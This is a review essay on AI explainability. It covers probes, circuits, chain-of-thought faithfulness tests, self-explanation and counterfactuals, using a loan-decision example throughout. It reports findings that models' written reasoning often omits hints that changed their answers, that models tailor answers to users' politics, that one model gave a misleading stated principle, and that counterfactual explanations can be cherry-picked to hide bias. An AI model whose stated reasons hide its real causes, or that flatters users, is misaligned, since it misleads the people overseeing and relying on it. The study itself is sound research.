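BERT may still have information about sentiment, despite the result for film reviews. A random network also responds differently to different words, so a probe can pick up on words like "terrible" without the network having computed anything useful. The probe's accuracy should therefore be compared with its accuracy on a random network rather than with guessing. For the map test, the random copies had Pythia's learned word representations but random later layers. Those representations alone accounted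 for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, so a probe on a later layer should be judged only by how much more of the variation it accounts for.

Beating random networks is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges, because it shows that training made a difference, not that the explanation is correct. The paper therefore also recommends comparisons with partly trained networks and networks with only some layers randomised, which test more specific alternatives. If several explanations fit equally well, it recommends reporting all of them rather than just the one the method happened to return.

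### What researchers can find in a language model

No one can list every circuit in a large language model, so researchers have to approximate. According to *ADAG* (2026), early studies altered parts of the model and observed the effect, which takes a lot of computation. More recent ones estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a part changes slightly. For a single prompt, this gives an attribution graph, a diagram of the parts that were active and how strongly each influenced the others and the next token (a word or part of a word). The parts can be neurons or learned features, and they then have to be sorted into labelled groups by hand, which takes a lot of time.

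Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated the sorting with a language model, which groups the parts based on short descriptions of them. They tested the method on questions about capitals that take two steps. For example, to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model might get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The method found a group for the middle step in 97 of 100 prompts. By automated measures, its groups were as interpretable as those made by people.

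This is one of the more encouraging results of 2026 on explaining single outputs. A model that had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would give the same answer, so only the internals can show whether Texas played a part. But the researchers knew which step to look for. The 97 is also how often the method found the step, not how often the answer depended on it. Showing dependence would require suppressing the Texas group and checking whether the answer changed. Even if it did, a direct link between Dallas and Austin could also be contributing. For prompts with no known middle step, Patel and colleagues offer only a proof of concept, in which they labelled graphs for 1,000 completions of Wikipedia text and had a language model pick out those worth a person's attention.

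Supporters think this is enough to build on. A review on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, reports that several groups have replicated the method behind these graphs. The review calls current tools imperfect but good enough to answer many important questions.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds signs of the uniqueness problem in larger models too, including Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to the same task. A large network has so many possible circuits that some very different ones will add up to nearly the same result, and the small difference doesn't matter unless the model was close to making a different decision. The proof doesn't establish how often researchers will come across such circuits.

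*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined how often different sets of neurons can explain the same answer. Using language models from three families, it tested every subset of each group of neurons that a study might report as responsible for an answer. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This fits the idea that a large network can leave less room for rival explanations, at least for some outputs. But two standard ways of disabling neurons, setting them to zero and replacing their activations with those from other inputs, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

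*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits found under different but defensible choices of analysis and concluded that they were not functionally interchangeable, which suggests that they are not just different descriptions of the same thing. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples with others that have the same meaning can also produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes accepting only circuits that come with a guarantee of stability.

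It is also unclear how much a circuit for one output reveals about other outputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracted circuits for individual examples at two levels of detail. Circuits made of large components were similar across examples, but largely the same components also appeared in circuits for other tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to the task but varied between examples. The study concludes that large components are too coarse to isolate how a model does a task, and that single neurons are too fine to describe the task in general. Variation between examples is not necessarily a fault for someone who wants to understand just one output, but it makes the explanation harder to check against similar cases.

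An attribution graph covers only one token, while an answer usually has many. Suppose the bank asked a language model to assess the applicant, and it wrote a page of reasoning before the word "refuse". A graph might trace that word back to a sentence on the page, but someone would then have to explain how the model came to write that sentence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that mechanistic explanations concern the network, which returns probabilities for the next token, while people use systems that choose among those tokens, call other software and sometimes combine several models.

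## The view that the model can state its own reasons

If a language model writes out its reasoning before refusing an application, the applicant can read that reasoning. If it returns only the decision, she can ask why and get a reply in ordinary English. Neither approach requires anyone to choose a neighbourhood, a reference applicant or a circuit.

Reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, called a chain of thought, can help produce the answer, because the model writes one token at a time and takes all the text so far as input for the next token. An explanation requested afterwards can't have contributed to the decision, because the model had already written the decision. The explanation might still be accurate, since the parameters that led to the decision also shape the explanation, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

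### The case for asking

Sentences can express relations that a list of numbers can't. Suppose the bank's language model makes the same decisions as the loan table and gives the applicant this reason: "Your income is low and your credit history is short, and either would have been enough for a refusal." This reason fits all eight decisions and shows her what she would have to change. The SHAP values of 0.333, 0.333 and 0.133 do neither. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds that people can ask the model follow-up questions, such as whether the recent move mattered.

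The model may also need the written steps to solve hard problems. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the model Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of a set of school mathematics problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it could reason in writing first.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether the content of the reasoning steps matters. They took questions that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue.

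| Task | Model's usual accuracy | Wrong answers after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions on many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The planted errors in the mathematics problems were wrong numbers or operations, while the others were misleading sentences. But the pattern also held among numerical errors alone, which led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time on a harder arithmetic task. Models are more likely to make mistakes on hard problems anyway, which could explain some of the rise. However, words from the planted error reappeared more often in the continuations that went wrong, so the written reasoning seems to constrain the answer more when the problem is hard for the model. Jia and Mu claim only that the text affects the answer, not that it describes the computation inside the network.

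Basu and Chakraborty instead removed one sentence of reasoning at a time. This changed 74% to 88% of the answers from OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks, but only 0.1% of GPT-5.4's judgements of whether a film review was positive. They call reasoning like GPT-5.4's decorative, which is too strong a conclusion from this test. The applicant would still be refused if any one of her three facts were removed, even though the facts together produced the refusal. Reasoning with redundant steps would behave in the same way. For Kimi-K2.5, removing a sentence changed only 1.4% of the mathematics answers, even though the model could hardly solve any of the problems without writing out its reasoning.

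### Using an explanation to predict the model

Mayne and colleagues make the most direct case that these explanations are informative. They reason that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do with similar inputs. Their measure is

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

A gain of 1 means the explanation corrects every wrong prediction, and a negative gain means it makes predictions worse. In the loan example, six kinds of applicant differ from the refused applicant in one or two facts, and the bank refuses five of them. Someone who knows only that the bank refused her might guess that it refuses all six.

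| What the person predicting has read | Correct predictions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5 of 6 | |
| "Either a low income or a short history is enough for a refusal" | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| "The reason is your low income" | 4 of 6 | −1 |

Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes/no questions about cases such as heart patients, employees who might resign and moral dilemmas. Five other language models then predicted how the 18 would answer in 7,000 similar cases. Reading a model's explanations improved the predictions for all 18, with gains between 11% and 37%. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users.

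Any sensible explanation might help in this way, whoever writes it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the advantage was small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes, so a different model's explanations could provide most of the benefit.

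Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of the explanations were also so misleading that all five predictors gave the wrong answer. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, killing four men, rather than swerve into four women. Its stated reason was the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

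The predictors were language models, and people might use the explanations differently. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with both people and language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive.

### Planting a cause and looking for it in the text

A model's account of its reasons is another output, so it needs checking like any other explanation. Training a model on loan officers' notes would reward accounts that resembled the notes, whether or not they described how the model decided. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have reached an answer, so even reasoning that appears before the answer may have been written after the decision.

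Checking is hard because nobody knows the true reasons in advance. The hint test gets around this by adding a cause that the researchers control:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint towards a particular wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to B.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

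The result is

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

In the loan example, the hint might be a branch manager's note recommending refusal. If the model approves an application without the note and refuses it with the note, but its reasoning mentions only the recent move, then the reasoning omits the note that changed the decision.

The model can also switch answers by chance, especially when there are only a few options. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

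Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They found that suggested answers and other biasing features changed models' answers without being mentioned in the reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when the models switched their answers, the reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. People often cite these figures as measures of how faithful the models are.

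### Three judges of the same texts

The last step of the test requires a judgement, because reasoning can refer to a hint in many ways. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, examined how much the judge matters. He gave 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 498 multiple-choice questions with hints of five types. In 10,276 cases, the answer switched to the hinted one. He then had three automated judges assess the reasoning in every case:

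- A set of 38 text patterns looked for phrases such as "the professor suggested". It found acknowledgements in 74.4% of cases.
- A combined method used the same patterns, then passed the cases they missed to a panel of three language models, which voted. It gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the text presented the hint as a reason for the answer. It gave 69.7%.

The disagreement was much larger for some hints than for others.

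| Type of hint | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Information obtained improperly | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Information about the grading | 80.6% | 77.7% |

For hints that gave an expert's opinion, these two judges agreed in 56.5% of cases. If they had decided at random with the same overall rates, they would have agreed in about 54%.

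The choice of judge also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the combined method, with 98.9%, and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 got 94.8% under the combined method and 74.8% under Claude Sonnet 4. It got 39% in the Anthropic study, but that study also used different prompts and a different version of the model.

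Young traces most of the disagreement to the use of two standards. Under the first, the reasoning must mention the hint, and under the second, it must present the answer as depending on the hint. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and concludes that the analysis also leads to B. This reasoning meets the first standard because it mentions the professor's suggestion, but fails the second because it presents the analysis as independent.

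Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one seems better for someone who wants to know the reason for the answer. The test includes only cases in which the answer changed after the hint appeared, so the professor's opinion probably made the difference, and a text that presents the answer as independent analysis is misleading. A mention of the opinion is still useful because it alerts the reader to a possible influence.

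The two standards don't explain everything. Claude Sonnet 4 was the more lenient judge for data attached to the question because it counted vague phrases, such as "expected format", as references to the hint.

This is a preprint by a single author, with no human judgements to compare the automated ones against. Its figures for the text patterns alone are also inconsistent. The rates for each type of hint average 82% across the cases, but the overall rate is given as 74.4%. The rates in the table above do match their totals, so this discrepancy doesn't affect the main comparison.

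### Can reasoning be faithful if it leaves out the hint?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the test because any short text about a large computation has to leave things out. Reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may therefore be incomplete rather than false.

Researchers had models write many answers to the same question and estimated the chance that at least one in a batch would mention the hint. For one small model and the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% with batches of 16. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its answers would reach about the same figure, and the applicant gets only one answer. For hints hidden in data or formatting, larger batches made little difference to the small models.

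Their other argument is stronger. They separated two ways in which a hint can raise the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = P(hint, old reasoning) − P(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = P(no hint, new reasoning) − P(no hint, old reasoning)

P is the probability of the hinted answer, and the new reasoning is what the model wrote after seeing the hint. The indirect effect measures how this reasoning changes P when the hint itself is removed. With the professor hint, the new reasoning raised P for all three small models, even when it never mentioned the professor. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer, rather than only justifying one the model had already chosen.

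But this covers only part of what an explanation should do. Suppose the manager's note leads the model to write a paragraph about the dangers of recent moves, and the paragraph then leads it to refuse. The paragraph contributed to the refusal, but the applicant would not learn from it that the note led the model to write it.

The study also shows how unreliable a language model can be at judging whether a text mentions the hint. The model that Zaman and Srivastava used agreed with their own readings 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. When most texts don't mention the hint, a judge can agree with people most of the time and still be poor at finding the texts that do. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

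### What the user gets to read

Many models produce a long chain of thought and then a shorter answer for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared the two in 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint.

| Where words related to the hint appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
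| Neither | 11.8% |

None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained any of the words. This suggests that people who read only the final answer miss a good deal. But the method only searched for keywords, including common ones such as "source" and "pattern", and a longer text is more likely to contain them by chance.

Tests with obvious hints are also becoming less informative. Mayne and colleagues point out that these tests work only if models follow the hints, which newer models do less often. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used subtler cues about what the user might like to hear. They asked models for views on questions such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and gave them evidence that the user was, for example, liberal or conservative. The evidence was either a plain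 summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history, and it came either in the user's message or as the result of a software tool.

They tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, and counted how often, when an answer matched the user's preference, the reasoning included an explicit decision to suit that preference. For all 15, this was more common with a plain summary than with raw material, and more common when the cue came in the user's message than through a tool. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. An answer can match someone's politics by coincidence, so the lack of such a decision in a single case doesn't prove that the reasoning left out a cause. But the same words produced different rates depending on where they appeared. Here too, the exact rates depended on the judge. A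 second judge gave higher rates for every model, but the main findings held.

This matters for a bank because a model might get the manager's opinion from an email in the file rather than from the person asking for a decision.

### Training models to match their own accounts

If explanations don't match behaviour, one response is to train models until they do. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose scoring a model's outputs in related groups instead of one at a time. A consistency score φ is 0 if the outputs fit together and −1 if they don't, and training then maximises

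usual training objective + λ × average φ

where λ sets how much consistency counts. For a chain of thought, the method takes the factors that the text presents as decisive, changes them in the input and checks whether the model behaves as the text implies.

Suppose the loan model writes that it refused the applicant because of her low income. The method raises her income to an adequate level and runs the model again. The model still refuses, because of her short history, so φ is −1. If the model instead writes that either problem alone was enough, the refusal should remain when the method corrects one problem and disappear when it corrects both. This is what happens, so φ is 0. Unlike training on officers' notes, this method compares the explanation with the model's own behaviour.

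Pres and colleagues note that models could do well on such a score in unhelpful ways, for instance by being so cautious that they never contradict themselves. The researchers would therefore also keep rewarding helpful and specific answers. They cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users. Their position paper argues for the approach and draws on other people's experiments.

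A consistent account can also leave out a cause, because the method changes only what the text mentions. Suppose the model refuses loans to people who have recently moved, but only if the branch manager has recommended refusal, and its explanation to an applicant is "We refused you because you moved recently." Without the move, the model would have approved the loan, so the explanation passes. The model would also have approved the loan without the manager's recommendation, but the method never tests this because the explanation doesn't mention the recommendation. Someone could test it separately, but only if they already suspected that it mattered.

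## The view that the user's task sets the standard

The last of the five views is that an explanation is good if it helps someone do something, so judging it requires knowing who wants it and what for. In the approaches described so far, the standard is mainly how well an explanation matches the model. But an account of the bank's refusal could match the model in every detail and still leave the applicant with no idea what to do next.

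### A word without an agreed meaning

The first argument for this view is that researchers never agreed on what they were trying to produce. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) noted that many researchers called their models interpretable without saying what that meant. He reasoned that either everyone shared a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it had "a quasi-scientific character". After reading the literature, he concluded that the term was ill-defined.

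People wanted interpretable models for different reasons. Some wanted to know whether they could trust a model, and others wanted to know whether it would still work when conditions changed. Scientists hoped for clues about causes, and critics of automated decisions wanted to check for discrimination. A method can serve one of these aims and be useless for the others. For instance, a program that shows a doctor similar past cases may help with a diagnosis without revealing anything about how the model works.

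Lipton found that even "transparent" had several meanings. It could mean that a person can work through the whole calculation, that each part of the model has a plain meaning, or that the training procedure is well understood. The training procedure for a linear model with thousands of features is well understood, but a person can't work through the whole calculation. A very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

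Later work did not settle the matter. *XAI Handbook* (2021), by Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, collects definitions from twelve works. Some define an explanation as an approximation of a complex model, some as an assignment of causal responsibility, and some as the set of features that contributed to an output. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), by Chen, Subhash and colleagues, reports similar confusion over the qualities an explanation should have, with papers using one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, still lists the lack of a precise definition among the obstacles to using explanations in medicine.

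Without a definition, researchers relied on their own sense of what makes a good explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) thinks this is a mistake because the people who understand a model best are poor judges of what would help a layperson. He instead surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other.

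One of Miller's main findings is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. Merrick and Taly relied on the same idea when they wanted the person asking for an explanation to choose the reference for SHAP. Miller also found that people prefer explanations that give causes to ones that give statistics, and that a good explainer considers what the listener already knows.

He also found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes. They pick one or two, and various biases affect the choice. This is a reason to keep explanations short, but a short explanation can leave out something the person needs. "Your income was too low" would sound like a normal explanation to the applicant, but it would lead her to fix only one of her two problems. Research on everyday explanation can show which explanations people will accept and understand, but it doesn't settle whether those explanations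 help them.

### One refusal and four tasks

Lipton points out that someone refused a loan might want to strengthen their next application or contest the decision because it rested on a false premise. The bank's developers and an outside auditor would have other purposes.

| Who is asking | What they want to do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant, planning ahead | Get a loan next year | She needs both an adequate income and a longer history. Having moved won't prevent approval |
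| The applicant, disputing the refusal | Get a mistake corrected | Which facts the bank used, what it recorded for each, and whether the records are true |
| A developer | Find faults in the model | A recent move adds 0.2, but only if income is low or history is short |
| An auditor | Check for unfair treatment | How scores and decisions differ across many applicants |

The advice for next year does not help the applicant with a dispute. Suppose the bank has recorded her income as inadequate when it is adequate. She has a legitimate complaint, but correcting the record would leave her score at 0.9 because of her short history. Correcting a mistake about the move would lower it only to 0.7. To find out whether a complaint could succeed, she needs to see the recorded facts and know how the model combines them. She cannot learn from any analysis of the model whether those facts are true.

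The developer's answer is the most informative about the model's form, and it may prompt a useful question, such as why moving should count only against people with a low income or a short history. But it could distract the applicant. She might turn down a job in another town to avoid the extra 0.2, even though an adequate income and a longer history would get her the loan wherever she lived.

An auditor can't rely on explanations of single decisions. Suppose the bank refuses 60% of recent movers and 30% of other applicants because they have a low income or a short history. A correct explanation of any one refusal would leave out the move, since moving never changes a decision, and the gap would appear only in the totals. The auditor would also want the scores, because if the bank raised its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8, it would start lending to people with a low income or a short history, except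 for those who had recently moved.

Chen, Subhash and colleagues draw a similar contrast. An explanation for a loan applicant can be short, but it must contain no false positives, meaning that if she changes the factors it lists, the output must change. Someone vetting a risk model for a hospital or a court may need an account of the whole model and be willing to spend hours on it.

### Three ways to test an explanation

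If the user's task sets the standard, the natural test is to give people the explanation and see how well they do the task. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes this from two less demanding kinds of test. The loan tests in the table are illustrations.

| Kind of test | Who takes part | A test for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The real users, doing the real task | Give refused applicants different explanations and count how many get a loan the next year |
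| Human-grounded | Any volunteers, doing a simplified task | Show volunteers an explanation and ask which changes would reverse the refusal |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Count the facts in the explanation, assuming that shorter is clearer |

Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence but take time and money, especially when the users are doctors or judges. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the explanations in these tests with explanations people have written for the same purpose. In a human-grounded test, volunteers might predict the model's output or pick the better of two explanations. A functionally grounded test takes little time or money, but it is informative only if someone has already shown that the quantity it measures matters to people.

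Much of the evidence for the other views comes from tests that are simpler than evaluating explanations in a real application. Selbæk and Hammer rebuilt a model's predictions from its SHAP values without involving people. Ribeiro and colleagues gave students a simplified task, asking whether they trusted a wolf classifier. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to establish when results from such tests carry over to real tasks. They imagined a large table showing how well each explanation method performs on each real task, which researchers could use to learn which tasks have similar needs. They acknowledged that filling it in would be expensive, since every cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

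### What people say they need

An easier way to find out which qualities matter for which task is to ask people. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online workers with investing experience. They rated twelve qualities of an explanation from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important) for several uses. Each expert considered one application, such as assessing loans or diagnosing patients, while the online workers all considered an investment adviser.

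| Use | Faithful | Complete | Easy to understand | Shows the model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the model (experts only) | 4.61 | 3.67 | 3.94 | 4.24 |
| Auditing the model | 4.66 | 4.28 | 3.60 | 4.06 |
| Making a decision with its help | 4.22 | 3.34 | 4.07 | 4.31 |
| Learning what it can and can't do | 4.10 | 3.45 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The experts' ratings varied significantly with what the explanation was used for, but not with the application. This suggests that an auditor of a loan model has more in common with an auditor of a hiring model than with a loan officer. Auditors need completeness much more than people making single decisions do, and they can tolerate explanations that are harder to read.

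Liao and colleagues conclude that people will give up some faithfulness for ease of understanding in certain uses, but their survey ratings support only a mild version of this. Faithfulness scored at least 4.10 for every use and had the highest average. Translucence, the survey's term for whether an explanation makes its own limitations clear, averaged nearly as high. Liao and colleagues found that few methods provide it. The checklist that Sarpong and Commey propose for attribution methods would be one way to do so.

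The survey also gives some support to Miller's complaint about experts' intuitions. The online workers rated explanations tailored to their own needs 3.88 on average, compared with 3.14 from the experts. But the samples were small, and Liao and colleagues caution that opinions about imagined situations may not predict how people behave. The survey also did not include using an explanation to appeal against a decision or to apply again.

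### Counterfactuals and who chooses them

For someone who plans to reapply, the obvious form of explanation is a counterfactual, which states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. The bank could tell the applicant, "If you had had an adequate income and a longer credit history, we would have approved the loan." Researchers use "recourse" to mean a person's ability to get a better decision by acting on such information. The bank can find counterfactuals by querying the model, so it doesn't have to publish the model or even understand it.

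This works very well in her case. No single change gets her the loan, and of the three possible pairs of changes, only income and history together do. The smallest counterfactual is therefore unique, and she can learn from it exactly what would have to change, which she could not learn from her SHAP values.

It still describes only the present model, and the bank might train a new one before she reapplies. A change that improves a score also may not make someone more likely to repay. Lipton notes that people can improve their debt ratio, one of the inputs to American credit scores, by asking for higher credit limits and spending as much as before. If many people do this, the score becomes a worse predictor. A lender therefore has some reason to keep its advice vague, even though the applicant needs specific advice.

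A decision can also have several true counterfactuals. Under the rule "refuse if income is low and history is short", which fits the bank's past files equally well, either a higher income or a longer history would be enough to get her the loan, and the bank can choose which to tell her. That choice matters to her if building a longer history would take five years and she could find a better-paid job in a month.

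*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the choice of counterfactual hides the role of the applicant's sex. Alice asks a lender, Bob, why he refused her. He tells her that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and gets the loan. But she would also have been accepted the first time if she had been a man. Bob had said he preferred explanations that change as few facts as possible, and by that standard he should have given her this second explanation.

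They define a counterfactual as cherry-picked if it is not the best available one by the provider's real criterion. The difficulty is that the provider can choose which criterion to announce after seeing the results. In one of their examples, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 has five counterfactuals:

| What would have got her the loan | Facts changed | Distance |
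|---|---|---|
| €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| €26,000, permanent job, aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| €35,000, male, aged 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| €30,000, permanent job, aged 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| €30,000, male, permanent job, aged 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Income and age are each scaled so that the full range in the example counts as 1, and a change of sex or type of job also counts as 1. If the lender says it reports the counterfactual with the fewest changes, it has to reveal that sex matters, but if it says it reports the closest counterfactual, it can tell the applicant to get a permanent job and a small raise. Both criteria are standard, and both descriptions of her situation are accurate.

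Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could catch a provider doing this. They used a standard set of census records and DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals by trying random changes. The imaginary provider claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided any that altered sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the provider's code would have found nothing wrong after checking ten people, but checking 100 would have exposed eight cases where a counterfactual with fewer changes was available.

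Detecting manipulation was harder without the exact random settings. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run produced counterfactuals with fewer changes on average, so an auditor can't assume that a provider with something to hide will give noticeably worse explanations. This is partly because DiCE stops at the first set of changes that works, and a more thorough search would leave less to chance. For a model as small as the loan table, an auditor could list every counterfactual. For larger models, Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the procedure in advance instead of trying to detect manipulation afterwards.

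### Experiments with people

Whether explanations help people is an empirical question, and several well-known experiments had disappointing results.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments, with 3,800 participants, on the kind of readable model that Rudin recommends. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model as a short linear formula with its coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

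For each apartment in the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's prediction. But they did not follow the model's predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

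The last two apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted them. In a later experiment, they added a note that the apartments were unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. In another, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula then corrected its mistakes better than similar participants had earlier.

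So a person can be better at predicting a model's output and worse at noticing when it is wrong, which counts against the assumption that people will spot a model's errors once they can read it. But the participants were online workers, and a specialist who spends weeks with a model, as Rudin's team did with the New York grid, might do better.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) examined whether simplified tests predict the results of realistic ones. They showed people 24 pictures of meals, with advice from a simulated AI on whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained its advice by either showing four similar meals or listing the ingredients it had recognised.

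In the simplified test, 183 participants used the explanations to predict what the AI would decide. In the realistic test, a separate experiment, participants made their own decisions about the meals with the AI's help. People preferred and trusted explanations that showed similar meals in the simplified test, and explanations that listed ingredients in the realistic one. Yet participants in the realistic test were better at recognising the AI's errors when they saw similar meals, so a designer who relied on their preferences would have chosen the explanation that was worse at revealing mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues think the simplified task misleads because it forces people to study the explanation, which they may not do when they are busy with a decision of their own.

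This affects the evidence that language models can explain themselves. Mayne and colleagues, like Hong and Roth, tested whether a model's explanations help others predict its answers, the kind of simplified task that Buçinca and colleagues warn about. Success on this task shows that the explanations contain information about the model, but not that they would help someone using the model make better decisions.

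Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured decisions directly in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They noted that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. In that situation, people would do best to accept every recommendation. Bansal and colleagues therefore used three tasks in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that a team could do better than either. Teams did outperform both, but explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

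An invented example shows how these effects can cancel out. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct.

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice overruled | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 76 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 86 |
| With explanations | 79 of 80 | 7 of 20 | 86 |

Because of the explanations, the officer accepts six more recommendations, three correct and three wrong. She makes as many right decisions as before, which is still more than the 80 she would make by accepting every recommendation. A bank that measured only how often she agreed with the model would think the explanations had worked.

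These experiments are from 2018 to 2020. The explanations in the apartment and nutrition studies were coefficients, photographs and lists of ingredients, so the results may not carry over to a language model that answers questions in conversation. But they do show that nobody should assume an explanation helps without testing it on the decision it is meant to support.

More recent guidance reflects this, although it is harder to put into practice. Lago and colleagues propose a framework for medical devices that has four criteria. An explanation should stay similar when the input barely changes, match what a human expert would point to, represent the model accurately, and improve the user's performance. Developers would report the results on a card that also states the intended audience and task. To demonstrate the framework, Lago and colleagues assessed heat maps for a model that finds lesions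 in artificial breast X-rays, but tested only the first three criteria, which can be assessed without doctors.

They also cite studies showing why the fourth is needed. In one, people took 140% longer to answer questions with a detailed type of diagram than with ordinary heat maps. Making the diagram interactive cut the time by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%. In other studies, misleading marks or biased explanations made medical readers less accurate.

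### Useful but misleading

If usefulness is the standard, a false explanation might pass. A company that wants customers to trust its model would find a misleading explanation useful if it increased their trust. In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, as reported by Buçinca and colleagues, participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they received misleading explanations than when they received truthful ones that revealed the bias.

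One reply is that explanations should be judged by how well they serve the user's task, not the company's. The people in that experiment needed to decide whether to trust the model, and the misleading explanations made them worse at deciding. A false explanation will often fail the user in the same way, as it would if the bank wrongly told the applicant that only her income mattered.

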